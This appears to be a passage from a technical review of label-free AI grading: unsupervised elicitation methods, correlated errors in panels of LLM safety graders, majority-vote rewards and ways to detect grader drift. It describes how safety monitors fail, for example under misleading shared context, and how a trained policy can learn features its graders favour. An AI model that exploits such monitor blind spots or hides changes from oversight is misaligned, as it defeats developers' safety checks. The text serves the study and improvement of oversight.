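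Wen and colleagues compared their labels with equally accurate labels that had randomly placed errors, and found that the random errors did more harm. They suspect that their labels fit the model's understanding of the task better. If so, the remaining mistakes are ones the model already tended to make.

### A preference for poems about the sun

Coherence maximization can find a concept only if it is salient to the model, meaning the model readily uses it to make sense of the data. Wen and colleagues showed this with an arbitrary preference. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. They then asked Llama 70B only which poem was better. Coherence maximization did no better than random guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

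A grader could have just as much trouble finding a hospital's local rules. If a hospital requires a warning that most doctors would leave out, the grader is unlikely to require it unless the prompt states the rule.

### When the prompt asks for something else

Stating the requirement may not be enough, though. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with a competing feature and told the model, Llama 3.1 8B, which feature they wanted. They did not test coherence maximization but prompted the model with its own earlier labels, which takes less compute. They also tested probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its answers.

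One dataset contained statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched political leaning better than factual correctness, as they should. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of one kind of probe still produced labels that matched political leaning better.

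The result was similar for reader comments on news sites. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, every label-free method except prompting with the model's own labels matched toxicity about as well as it matched explicitness, or better.

Canavan and colleagues also added irrelevant cues to mathematics problems with two candidate solutions. One cue was "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by one of the two answers at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers think the professor's opinion did more damage because it is more salient. In safety grading, a reply that mentions a doctor's approval might have a similar effect, but the study did not test this.

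The same methods were often confident on questions with no correct answer. On a mixture of mathematics solutions and political value judgments, they were about as confident about the politics as about the mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that a model prompted with its own labels ended up classifying every politically liberal answer as correct. A safety grader could likewise become certain of one side of a question on which doctors disagree.

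### Partial help from ensembles and easy examples

An ensemble combines many predictors in the hope that some of them track the intended feature. Canavan and colleagues built theirs from 128 or 256 predictors, which were either random probes or principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. In one version, they added the predictors one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the ensemble so far on at least half the items. In another, they gave more weight to predictors that were better at judging which of two numbers is larger, an easy task with known answers.

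Only the ensembles of principal components avoided political leaning on the PolitiFact statements. They did not avoid toxicity on the reader comments, so a developer can't rely on them. Reversing predictors to match the rest may even strengthen the wrong feature if most of the predictors track it.

Training a probe on the easy number comparisons did not solve the PolitiFact problem either. The probe did better at telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, the test here closest to safety grading. A method's score on this test is the probability that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so 0.5 is chance. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, as may be common in practice, no other label-free method scored above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

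### The proof that consistency is not enough

The objection behind these tests dates from 2023 and concerns a method called contrast-consistent search. Burns and colleagues had proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It trains a probe on pairs of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes", written x⁺, and "Are cats mammals? No", written x⁻. If p is the probability of truth that the probe assigns to each text, training minimizes

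$$\bigl[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\bigr]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when the probe gives one of the texts a probability of 0. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would meet these conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature can meet both conditions. Let h(q) be 1 or 0 for each question q according to any rule, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Set p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The first term of the loss becomes [h − h]², which is zero. The second term is also zero because either h or 1 − h is zero, so the loss is as low as possible.

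A majority-vote reward has the same weakness, because a grader that follows any fixed rule always agrees with itself.

The proof shows that such probes can exist but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind also ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing movie reviews. Label-free probes on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model then did no better than chance at recognizing positive reviews, and many had learned to detect the added word instead. When the prompt said what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. The researchers caution that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

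One objection to more elaborate consistency methods is that a capable model also represents what other people believe, and those beliefs can be consistent too. Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability, which measures how well the model can predict each label from the others, answers this objection. It penalizes arbitrary rules because the model would find their labels hard to predict. But a model can easily recognize political leaning, so labels that follow it could still predict one another well.

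### Moral judgments

Moral judgment is closer to safety than mathematics is, and coherence maximization has done well on it. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied the method to four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 everyday judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, its labels matched people's at least 81% of the time with every model. That was better than prompted chat models and similar to fine-tuning on human labels.

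Accuracy rose more on commonsense morality than on utilitarian questions, which asked which of two situations was more pleasant. On commonsense morality, it rose from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral 7B. On utilitarian questions, it rose from 52% to 60% and from 49% to 60%, respectively.

These figures measure agreement with crowdsourced opinion. The second set of questions came from annotators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and its creators had discarded ambiguous items. The results therefore show that, on fairly clear cases, the models' salient view of morality is close to a common view among such annotators. They provide little evidence about cases where people disagree.

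Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias, using 8,094 statements that a particular group has, or should have, a particular human right. Coherence maximization did not affirm the right in 4.1% of cases, compared with 12.0% for base models and 9.9% for chat models. This is weaker evidence, because a method that labeled every statement true would have made no errors.

### The argument and the main reply

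The case against trusting a grader because it is consistent has three premises:

1. Consistency selects a feature that is salient to the model. Many sets of labels are consistent, and a method without trusted labels has little besides the model's own expectations to choose between them. The ensembles that avoided political leaning show that this is a strong tendency, not a law.
2. The salient feature may not be the intended one. The sun poems and the PolitiFact statements are clear examples.
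3. The labels alone do not show which feature the method selected. Suppose every reply in a dataset that includes the necessary warning also has a cautious tone, and no other reply does. A grader that checks for the warning and one that responds to tone will produce identical labels.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a similar ambiguity in probes trained on a model's truthful answers. These probes could be tracking either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output.

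If the premises hold, a grader can be consistent without applying the intended standard. Canavan and colleagues warn that this kind of failure could go unnoticed until it became catastrophic.

The main reply is that for widely understood concepts, such as helpfulness, the salient feature is often the intended one. The results on Alpaca and on everyday moral judgments support this, as does the assistant trained without human labels. Qiu and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that because a pretrained model has learned from a vast amount of text, a false set of beliefs that conflicts with this text should be less coherent than a true one. They leave open whether this is enough to single out one best set of beliefs.

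Their experiments also suggest some caution about chat models, which are often used as safety graders. They measured how closely coherence matched the ratings users gave eight language models. Using a larger model to measure coherence improved the match more when that model was a base model than when it was a chat model.

This argument probably holds for much of safety grading, because a pretrained model was trained on enough text to recognize that instructions for poisoning someone are dangerous. It is less convincing for the dosage reply, where competent doctors disagree about the warning and both a strict and a lenient standard are coherent. A grader could settle on either standard, and the developer might want the other.

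In Wen and colleagues' plan, people would still write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended. Coherence maximization would label which response follows each principle better.

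## Panels of several graders

A developer worried that one grader applies the wrong standard can add graders from other companies, which may not share its systematic errors. If one grader labels the dosage reply "safe" despite the missing warning and four others label it "unsafe", the majority label is "unsafe". The benefit depends on the graders making different mistakes, and in most tests they make many of the same ones.

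### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for panels goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number k of voters choose between two verdicts, and each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

As with repeated votes by one grader, the chance that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the panel grows if p is above ½ and falls toward 0 if p is below ½. The majority of a nine-grader panel is right 90% of the time if each grader is right 70% of the time, but only 27% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

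The theorem therefore requires that voters be better than chance and that their errors be independent. Independence means that one grader's mistake on an item doesn't change the probability that the next grader will make it too. Panels of language models can fail either condition, and the two failures need different remedies.

### Effective votes

To measure how far a panel falls short of independence, an analyst marks each grader's verdict on each item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The correlation φ between two graders' marks is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. If all k graders have the same error variance σ², and φ is the average correlation between pairs, the variance of the panel's average error is

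$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl(1+(k-1)\varphi\bigr)$$

An average over n independent graders would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

Nine graders with an average correlation φ of 0.391 provide 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. Five such graders already provide about 1.95, and no number of them can provide more than 1/φ, which is about 2.6.

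The formula measures only how redundant the graders are. Nine independent graders that are each right 40% of the time have nine effective votes, but their majority is usually wrong.

### Nine graders on inference and preference tasks

The figures in that example come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, AlphaNLI, the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. Each item in these three datasets has labels from 100 people, and Kohli took their majority label as the right answer. The fourth test used pairs of responses from RewardBench. The graders judged 1,000 items from each dataset.

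Kohli also estimated how accurate each panel would have been if its graders had made independent errors. The simulation drew each of the nine votes independently, using the rates at which that grader confused one label with another. These rates were calculated separately for items with low, medium and high disagreement among people.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single grader | Panel with independent errors |
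|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel's accuracy was 22 points lower than predicted for graders with independent errors, and only 0.2 points higher than its best member's. On the other datasets, the best member beat the panel. But a developer needs trusted labels to know which grader is best, and the panel was more accurate, on average, than a grader picked at random. The nine graders averaged about 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel.

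Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence than it would be if the graders' errors were independent. All nine graders agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Kohli calculates that with independent errors, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

Choosing graders from different companies helped little. On MNLI, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The pair with the most correlated errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the graders to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456, which left 1.94 effective votes. Removing any one of six graders from the panel made it more accurate.

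Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli chose a third of the items from those that people disagreed on most. But ambiguity explains only some of the shared errors, because the panel had just 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

These were language-inference and preference tasks, not safety verdicts. RewardBench contains some safety comparisons, but the figures in the table combine them with the other categories.

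### Safety graders that see the same context

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six open-weight models, each with 7 to 32 billion parameters, judge 200 items from each of six safety datasets. The panel flagged an item if at least four models called it unsafe. Working alone, the models wrongly flagged an average of 36.4% of benign items, while the panel wrongly flagged 21.6%. Correlated errors account for 13 points of the panel's rate, which would have been 8.6% if the models' errors had been independent.

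The researchers then gave every grader the same context, which pointed to the wrong verdict, and had them judge the items again. For comparison, they repeated the test with neutral context.

| Context | Average grader's false alarms | Panel's false alarms | Average grader's misses | Panel's misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 56.5% | 43.0% | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Misleading | 87.5% | 100% | 22.1% | 7.7% |

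With the misleading context, the panel flagged every benign item in all six datasets. The graders had become worse than chance on benign items, so the majority vote made the result worse, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. Hu and Qu predicted the panel's false-alarm rate to within a point in both conditions from each grader's own rate, assuming independent errors. Extra correlation was therefore not the cause, and a count of effective votes would not have revealed the problem.

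Even with neutral context, the average grader was wrong on more than half of the benign items, but the panel did better. Much of the difference comes from counting three-to-three ties as "safe". Six independent graders that each raise false alarms 56.5% of the time would reach the four votes needed for an "unsafe" verdict only 47% of the time.

The graders followed a push toward "unsafe" about 75% of the time but a push toward "safe" only about 17% of the time, so the panel's misses hardly changed. Results for larger models could differ. In a smaller test of four OpenAI models, the misleading context reversed between 8% and 100% of correct "safe" verdicts, depending on the model and dataset.

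Developers can keep the other graders' verdicts or a common summary from biasing a panel by leaving them out of each grader's context. But every grader has to see the reply it is grading, and the reply itself can bias them all in the same direction. Most of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's graders favored a false apology, so a majority vote among them would probably have favored it too.

### Debate among graders

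In a debate, graders read each other's reasoning before the final verdict, so they share context by design. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, had one model compare two responses and another criticize its verdict, for up to three rounds. The researchers changed something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the responses, the length of one response, or a claim that most people preferred one. They counted how often the final verdict stayed the same.

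Consistency fell after the first round of debate in all nine model pairings that Ma and colleagues tested, and it did not recover in later rounds. When DeepSeek-V3 played both roles on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, its verdict stayed the same after the order of the answers changed 82.1% of the time without debate and 71.5% after one round. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. However, their measure counts every changed verdict as bias, and they encouraged the critic to disagree, so some of the drop may be ordinary instability.

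GPT-4o-mini's consistency across orders fell from 79.3% to 64.8% over three rounds with a second copy of GPT-4o-mini as its critic, but rose to 83.1% with a critic that the researchers had modified so that order could not affect it. The modified critic was also a different model from GPT-4o-mini, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the critic's bias.

Ma and colleagues also tested a panel without debate. Several models gave separate verdicts, and a final grader either chose one of them or wrote its own. Overall consistency stayed within about two points of a single grader's, and consistency across orders sometimes improved with a larger panel. These tests concerned general preferences, but they suggest that safety graders, too, should reach their verdicts before seeing those of other graders.

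### Vetoes and other thresholds

A majority is a poor rule if most graders tend to accept bad outputs. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports this tendency among 14 models that graded feedback other models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most of them accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a grader that accepted everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

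A majority vote of the 14 graders caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects an item if a small number of graders object. With a threshold of four objections, the panel caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. If 75 of 1,000 items were invalid, the veto would catch about 23 invalid items instead of 14, but it would also reject about 42 valid ones.

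All 14 graders missed the same roughly 26% of the invalid feedback, so no threshold could have caught it. The researchers also needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

The table shows the same trade-off for an invented panel of nine safety graders. Each one catches 40% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. In the second column, all errors are independent. In the third, all nine graders miss the same quarter of the unsafe replies and each catches about 53% of the rest, so each still catches 40% overall.

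| "Unsafe" votes needed to flag a reply | Unsafe replies missed, independent errors | Unsafe replies missed, shared blind spot | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 25% | 37% |
| 2 | 7% | 26% | 7% |
| 3 | 23% | 30% | 0.8% |
| 5 (majority) | 73% | 56% | Almost 0% |

A lower threshold misses fewer unsafe replies but raises more false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are unsafe. With independent errors, lowering the threshold from three votes to two catches about eight more unsafe replies and flags about 60 more safe ones. With the shared blind spot, it still flags about 60 more safe replies but catches only about two more unsafe ones. Correlated errors thus make a veto miss more unsafe replies and raise more false alarms for each additional one it catches.

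The majority misses fewer replies when the graders share a blind spot than when their errors are independent. This is because, with a shared blind spot, the graders are right slightly more than half the time on the replies outside it, so voting helps there.

A veto suits graders that accept too much, but not every safety grader does. Llama Guard 4 missed most of the unsafe responses in SalamahBench, while Hu and Qu's graders, working alone, wrongly flagged more than a third of benign items on average. If six graders with that error rate erred independently, a veto by any one of them would flag about 93% of benign items. A developer has to know whether the graders accept or reject too much before choosing a threshold.

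Missing verdicts can also change a panel's decision. In Jain and colleagues' study, 9.7% of the verdicts were initially unusable, mostly because of formatting problems. A missing verdict counts as an objection under a rule that requires enough acceptances, but as an acceptance under a veto. When the verdicts are about safety, a veto can let a reply through if graders fail to answer.

### Aggregation that models dependence

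An analyst can change how much each vote counts instead of moving the threshold. If two graders almost always vote alike, the second vote adds little evidence, and counting both at full weight gives their shared verdict too much influence.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, represent these links with a model from physics, originally a description of magnets whose neighboring particles tend to align. Let Jᵢ be 1 if grader i votes "unsafe" and 0 if it votes "safe". In their most general version, the log-odds that the reply is unsafe are

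$$\log\frac{P(\text{unsafe}\mid J)}{P(\text{safe}\mid J)} = b_0 + \sum_i a_i J_i + \sum_{i<j} b_{ij} J_i J_j$$

The weight aᵢ applies to grader i's vote, and bᵢⱼ is an adjustment made when graders i and j both vote "unsafe". The adjustment is zero if the link between the two graders is equally strong on safe and unsafe replies. If this holds for every pair, the rule reduces to a weighted vote, though estimating the weights correctly still requires accounting for the links.

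Rules that assume graders err independently can provably keep making errors however many graders join the panel, even if each grader is better than chance. In an invented example, each grader independently votes "unsafe" on 40% of safe replies. On unsafe replies the graders' votes are correlated, so that 90% of them vote "unsafe" in four cases out of five and only 10% do in the fifth. Each grader is right 60% of the time on safe replies and 74% of the time on unsafe ones, yet a huge panel that follows the majority still misses a fifth of the unsafe replies. A rule that took this pattern into account would make almost no errors, because when only 10% of a huge panel votes "unsafe", the reply must be unsafe. A safe reply would have drawn about 40%.

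Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their method with six graders on three tasks, learning the pattern from the votes without the true labels. The task closest to safety was judging whether online comments were toxic, measured against the majority view of human annotators. A plain majority vote was 69% accurate, a weighted vote that assumed independence was 72% accurate, and the general model was 79% accurate. Accuracy rose from 80% with a plain majority to 90% for judging whether a passage answered a question, and from 60% to 68% for spotting false summaries.

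Kohli's results are less encouraging. One established method estimates each grader's error rates from the votes alone, and another weights graders by their accuracy on labeled items. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting on any dataset. Weights based on the graders' error correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. The two studies used different tasks and methods, and Kohli did not test the model with pairwise adjustments.

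No method of this kind can recover information that the votes do not contain. If every grader treats replies without the dosage warning exactly as it treats safe replies, the votes will look the same in both cases.

### A panel's verdict as a reward

A panel that is not being trained can set the reward without a feedback loop, as a single frozen grader can, but its systematic errors still affect the policy. Voting cancels a bias that only a few graders have, but it consistently rewards answers that fit a bias most of them share.

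*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared other models' majority answers with a model's own as targets for training in mathematics. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 grade-school problems. Liu then fine-tuned it on up to two solutions per problem whose answers matched the target. The target was the majority answer of three other models, the model's own majority answer, or the true answer. Liu repeated the experiment with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, the source of the training problems.

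| Target | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | +9.0 | +3.7 |
| Agreement with other models | +4.5 | −1.3 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| True answers | +5.5 | +0.3 | +10.5 | +1.7 |

On MATH-500, the other models' answers gave the smaller policy most of the gain that true answers did. The larger policy gained no more from them than from its own majority answers. Liu suggests that a stronger policy's own answers are already reliable enough. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the 7B policy gained less on GSM8K from true answers than from either label-free target, so differences of a few points may be noise.

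The three other models were larger than the 1.5B policy, and two of them specialized in mathematics, so their skill may explain some of the gain that Liu attributes to their independence. Liu also sampled the solutions only once and kept the targets fixed during training, so the experiment does not test whether a panel prevents the collapse that can follow when labels keep changing.

Separate evidence suggests that different models give more independent answers than repeated samples from one model. Across five benchmarks, Liu found an average error correlation of 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. For a panel of four, the formula for effective votes gives about 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 votes, respectively. Mixing families helps, but four models from different families still provide less information than two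 independent models would.

Even this modest independence goes a long way in mathematics, because wrong answers scatter. Liu's formula for how often a whole panel agrees on the same wrong answer makes the point precisely. In the simplest version, with k models of average accuracy a and error correlation φ, the rate is

$$s^k \prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{(1-a)c + j}{c + j}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{\varphi} - 1$$

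The product is the chance that all k models are wrong, and s is the chance that a wrong model gives the most common wrong answer. If four models are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, all four are wrong on about 5% of items, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent. If s is ½, as it might be in mathematics, they agree on the same wrong answer about 0.3% of the time. With only two possible verdicts, s is 1, so they agree on the wrong verdict whenever they are all wrong, which is about 5% of the time.

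The product also fits Kohli's data well. Given the nine graders' average error rate of 32.5% and correlation of 0.391, it predicts that all nine will be wrong on 4.7% of MNLI items, and Kohli counted 5.1%. When Liu's panel of four was unanimous, its answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 70.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. A reward from a safety panel would probably be less reliable than the mathematics results suggest, though nobody has trained a policy on such a reward and measured the difference.

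Liu's models also solved each problem without seeing the policy's solutions, so the policy could not influence their answers. A safety panel has to read the reply it is grading, so the policy can learn which features most of the graders favor.

Free-form replies allow another kind of reward from a different model, without any vote. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward a policy for text that a separate, frozen model finds likely. If the reward for a reply y is the log of its probability under the frozen model π_v, the policy's average reward is

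$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi_v(y)] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_v) - H(\pi)$$

where H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its replies are. The first term pulls the policy toward the frozen model. The second rewards less variety, so without other constraints the best policy would always give the frozen model's single most likely reply. This is a form of sharpening, but toward another model's preferences.

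Gorbett and Shirazi trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on general instructions, using a version of this reward that scores each token. Two graders preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons, counting ties as half. For one small Qwen model, the win rate was 70% with the best frozen model, 63% with the Qwen model itself in that role, and 55.8% with a network with random weights, so not all of the gain came from the other model's judgment.

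They warn that the policy could drift toward the frozen model's style, although they did not see this in short runs. They did not test safety. If the frozen model usually leaves out the dosage warning, it will assign a higher probability to a reply without the warning, and the reward will train the policy to leave it out too.

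## What can be detected without trusted labels

No analysis of the votes alone can settle whether a majority label is right, however large or unanimous the vote.

### Two worlds with the same votes

Take 1,000 medical replies, 100 of which give the usual dose but leave out the warning. A grader returns "safe" for those 100 in 95% of its verdicts. In one possible world the warning makes no difference to patients, and all 100 replies are safe. In another, patients come to harm without it, and all 100 are unsafe. The replies contain the same words in both worlds, and the grader has only the words to go on, so its verdicts have the same probabilities in both. If V stands for everything a developer could record about the votes, then

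$$P(V \mid \text{all 100 safe}) = P(V \mid \text{all 100 unsafe})$$

An alarm that depends only on V must go off equally often in both worlds. If it catches the error 90% of the time in the world where the replies are unsafe, it also gives a false alarm 90% of the time in the world where they are safe.

More verdicts or more graders don't help, because V can include them all. Training doesn't help either, because majority-vote labels depend only on the votes. The trained grader and its entire training record are therefore the same in both worlds. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* likewise describes a wrong prevailing view as "generally unidentifiable" without outside supervision.

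### Assumptions that would break the tie

To tell the worlds apart, a developer has to assume something that the votes do not show. One candidate is that graders make independent errors. Suppose three graders err independently, and each is as accurate on safe replies as on unsafe ones. If grader i is right with probability pᵢ, and Aᵢⱼ is the fraction of replies on which graders i and j agree, then

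$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Three graders form three pairs, and the pairs' agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees on 68% of replies, each grader is right either 80% of the time or 20% of the time. Both solutions produce the same agreement rates, because swapping all the true labels turns one into the other. To choose between them, the developer also has to assume that the graders are usually right.

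Safety graders may violate both assumptions. Balasubramanian and colleagues list shared training data, architectures, prompts and failure modes as reasons graders' errors are linked. Linked errors make accuracy estimates based on agreement too high. Suppose all three graders always misjudge the same 20% of replies, and each is independently right 95% of the time on the rest. Their true accuracy is 76%, but every pair agrees on 92% of replies, so the formula gives an accuracy of 96%.

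A known minimum accuracy would break the tie only if it held for the disputed replies. A grader could be right on 90% of the 1,000 replies and wrong on all 100 that leave out the warning, so a good average on a public test doesn't establish its accuracy on those 100. Some graders fall below 50% accuracy on a whole class of items, as Hu and Qu's safety graders did on benign items when the graders were given extra context.

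### What a saved copy can show

Amplification is easier to detect than error because it is a change from an earlier state. If the grader returned "safe" for the 100 replies 60% of the time before training and does so 95% of the time now, the share has risen by 35 percentage points. A developer who kept a copy of the original grader can measure this rise without knowing whether the replies are safe. But the measurement cannot show whether the rise did any harm, because the grader became more accurate if the replies are safe and less accurate if they are not.

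Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, developed a procedure for detecting changes in a model's conduct after further training. Adapted to a grader, it could work like this:

1. Before training, the developer saves the grader along with its prompt, safety policy and sampling settings.
2. The developer sets aside a fixed set of replies that never enter training, such as 200 for each combination of harm category and language. The replies need no labels.
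3. The saved grader judges each reply ten times, and then ten times more. The difference between the two batches shows how much change chance alone produces.
4. At each checkpoint, the current grader judges each reply ten times.
5. For each category and language, the developer calculates the change in the share of "unsafe" verdicts and the change in the vote share of the saved grader's prevailing view.

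The last step needs both figures because opposite changes can cancel. If verdicts go from 60% to 95% "safe" on each reply in one half of the set, and from 60% to 95% "unsafe" on each reply in the other half, the overall share of "unsafe" verdicts stays at 50%, even though the verdicts on every reply have become more one-sided.

The developer can also use the second batch to avoid overestimating the baseline, by finding the prevailing view in one batch and measuring its share in the other. If the same ten verdicts were used for both, a grader that is evenly split on a reply would show a majority share of 62% on average, because one side usually wins by chance. The inflated baseline would hide some amplification.

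The comparison should also cover the grader with and without written reasoning. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, the same model's answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. Kaplan did not test graders, but a change in a grader could stay hidden in the same way.

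If the grader runs on another company's servers, the developer may not be able to save a copy and can only store its old verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compares grader versions on fixed items and includes placebo changes to the information each version received. The researchers say they would have overclaimed three of their effects without the placebos.

### How large a change has to be

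Suppose the share of "unsafe" verdicts in one category falls from 40% to 35%. To find out whether chance could explain this, the developer calculates the change for each of the n replies and the standard deviation s of those changes. The standard error of the average change is s/√n, and s has two sources:

$$s^2 \approx \tau^2 + \frac{v_0 + v_1}{k}$$

Here τ is the standard deviation of the real change across replies, and k is the number of verdicts per reply. The terms v₀ and v₁ are the average variances of a single verdict from the saved and current graders. With the plausible values τ = 0.15, v₀ = 0.10, v₁ = 0.08 and k = 10, s is about 0.20. For 200 replies the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the change runs from −7.8 to −2.2 points. This interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

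Most of that precision comes from using the same replies for both graders. If each grader had judged a different random set of 200, the interval would run from −12.7 to +2.7 points. Doubling the number of replies would cut the margin from 2.8 points to 2.0, while even unlimited verdicts on the original 200 would cut it only to 2.1.

Translations of one reply don't count as separate replies in a figure that combines languages. Kaplan had the same problem with six paraphrases of each question, and estimated the error by resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases.

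A developer who checks many categories will also see false alarms. Six categories and six languages make 36 comparisons, and at the 95% level about two of them will appear to have changed when nothing has. Widening the margin to 4.6 points keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, and a five-point fall is still large enough to detect. If the developer repeats the checks at 20 checkpoints, the margin has to grow to 5.7 points, which is too wide to detect that fall.

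In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a standard test repeated after every new observation without such a correction gave a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative keeps a running score of the evidence that the grader has changed. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied by a new factor after each verdict. If the grader is unchanged, the factor averages 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer checks. Applied to a fixed set of items, the method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. Li's items had human labels, but these never change and so cancel out of the comparison, which means the method should also work on unlabeled replies. The tests covered general response quality and summaries, not safety.

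Separate checks for each topic or kind of conduct are necessary, even though they produce more false alarms. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's overall score across seven kinds of conduct did not change, although two of the seven clearly shifted. Li simulated a mild decline in quality within a single topic, and a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it.

A frozen grader can make the same comparison for a policy by scoring outputs from its saved and current versions. Kaplan argues that the grader's biases cancel if they stay constant, unless the policy changes only in ways the grader cannot detect. But they may cancel only partly. If a grader flags 60% of unsafe replies and 10% of safe ones, a real rise in unsafe replies from 10% to 20% appears as a rise in flagged replies from 15% to 20%, which is in the right direction but half the size.

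### Warning signs during training

Developers also watch the training run itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, lists warning signs that tend to appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly fails. They include a drop in the policy's entropy from about 0.4 to below 0.05, a shrinking spread of rewards within each group, and a jump in KL divergence from the base model.

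These measures are harder to interpret with majority-vote rewards, because successful training moves several of them in the same direction as failed training. As the samples come to agree on one answer, right or wrong, the reward approaches 1 and its spread approaches zero. In the small training runs by He and colleagues, the samples came to agree even when almost all the majority labels were wrong. Entropy also fell faster with majority votes than with true answers, but a developer without true answers can't make that comparison.

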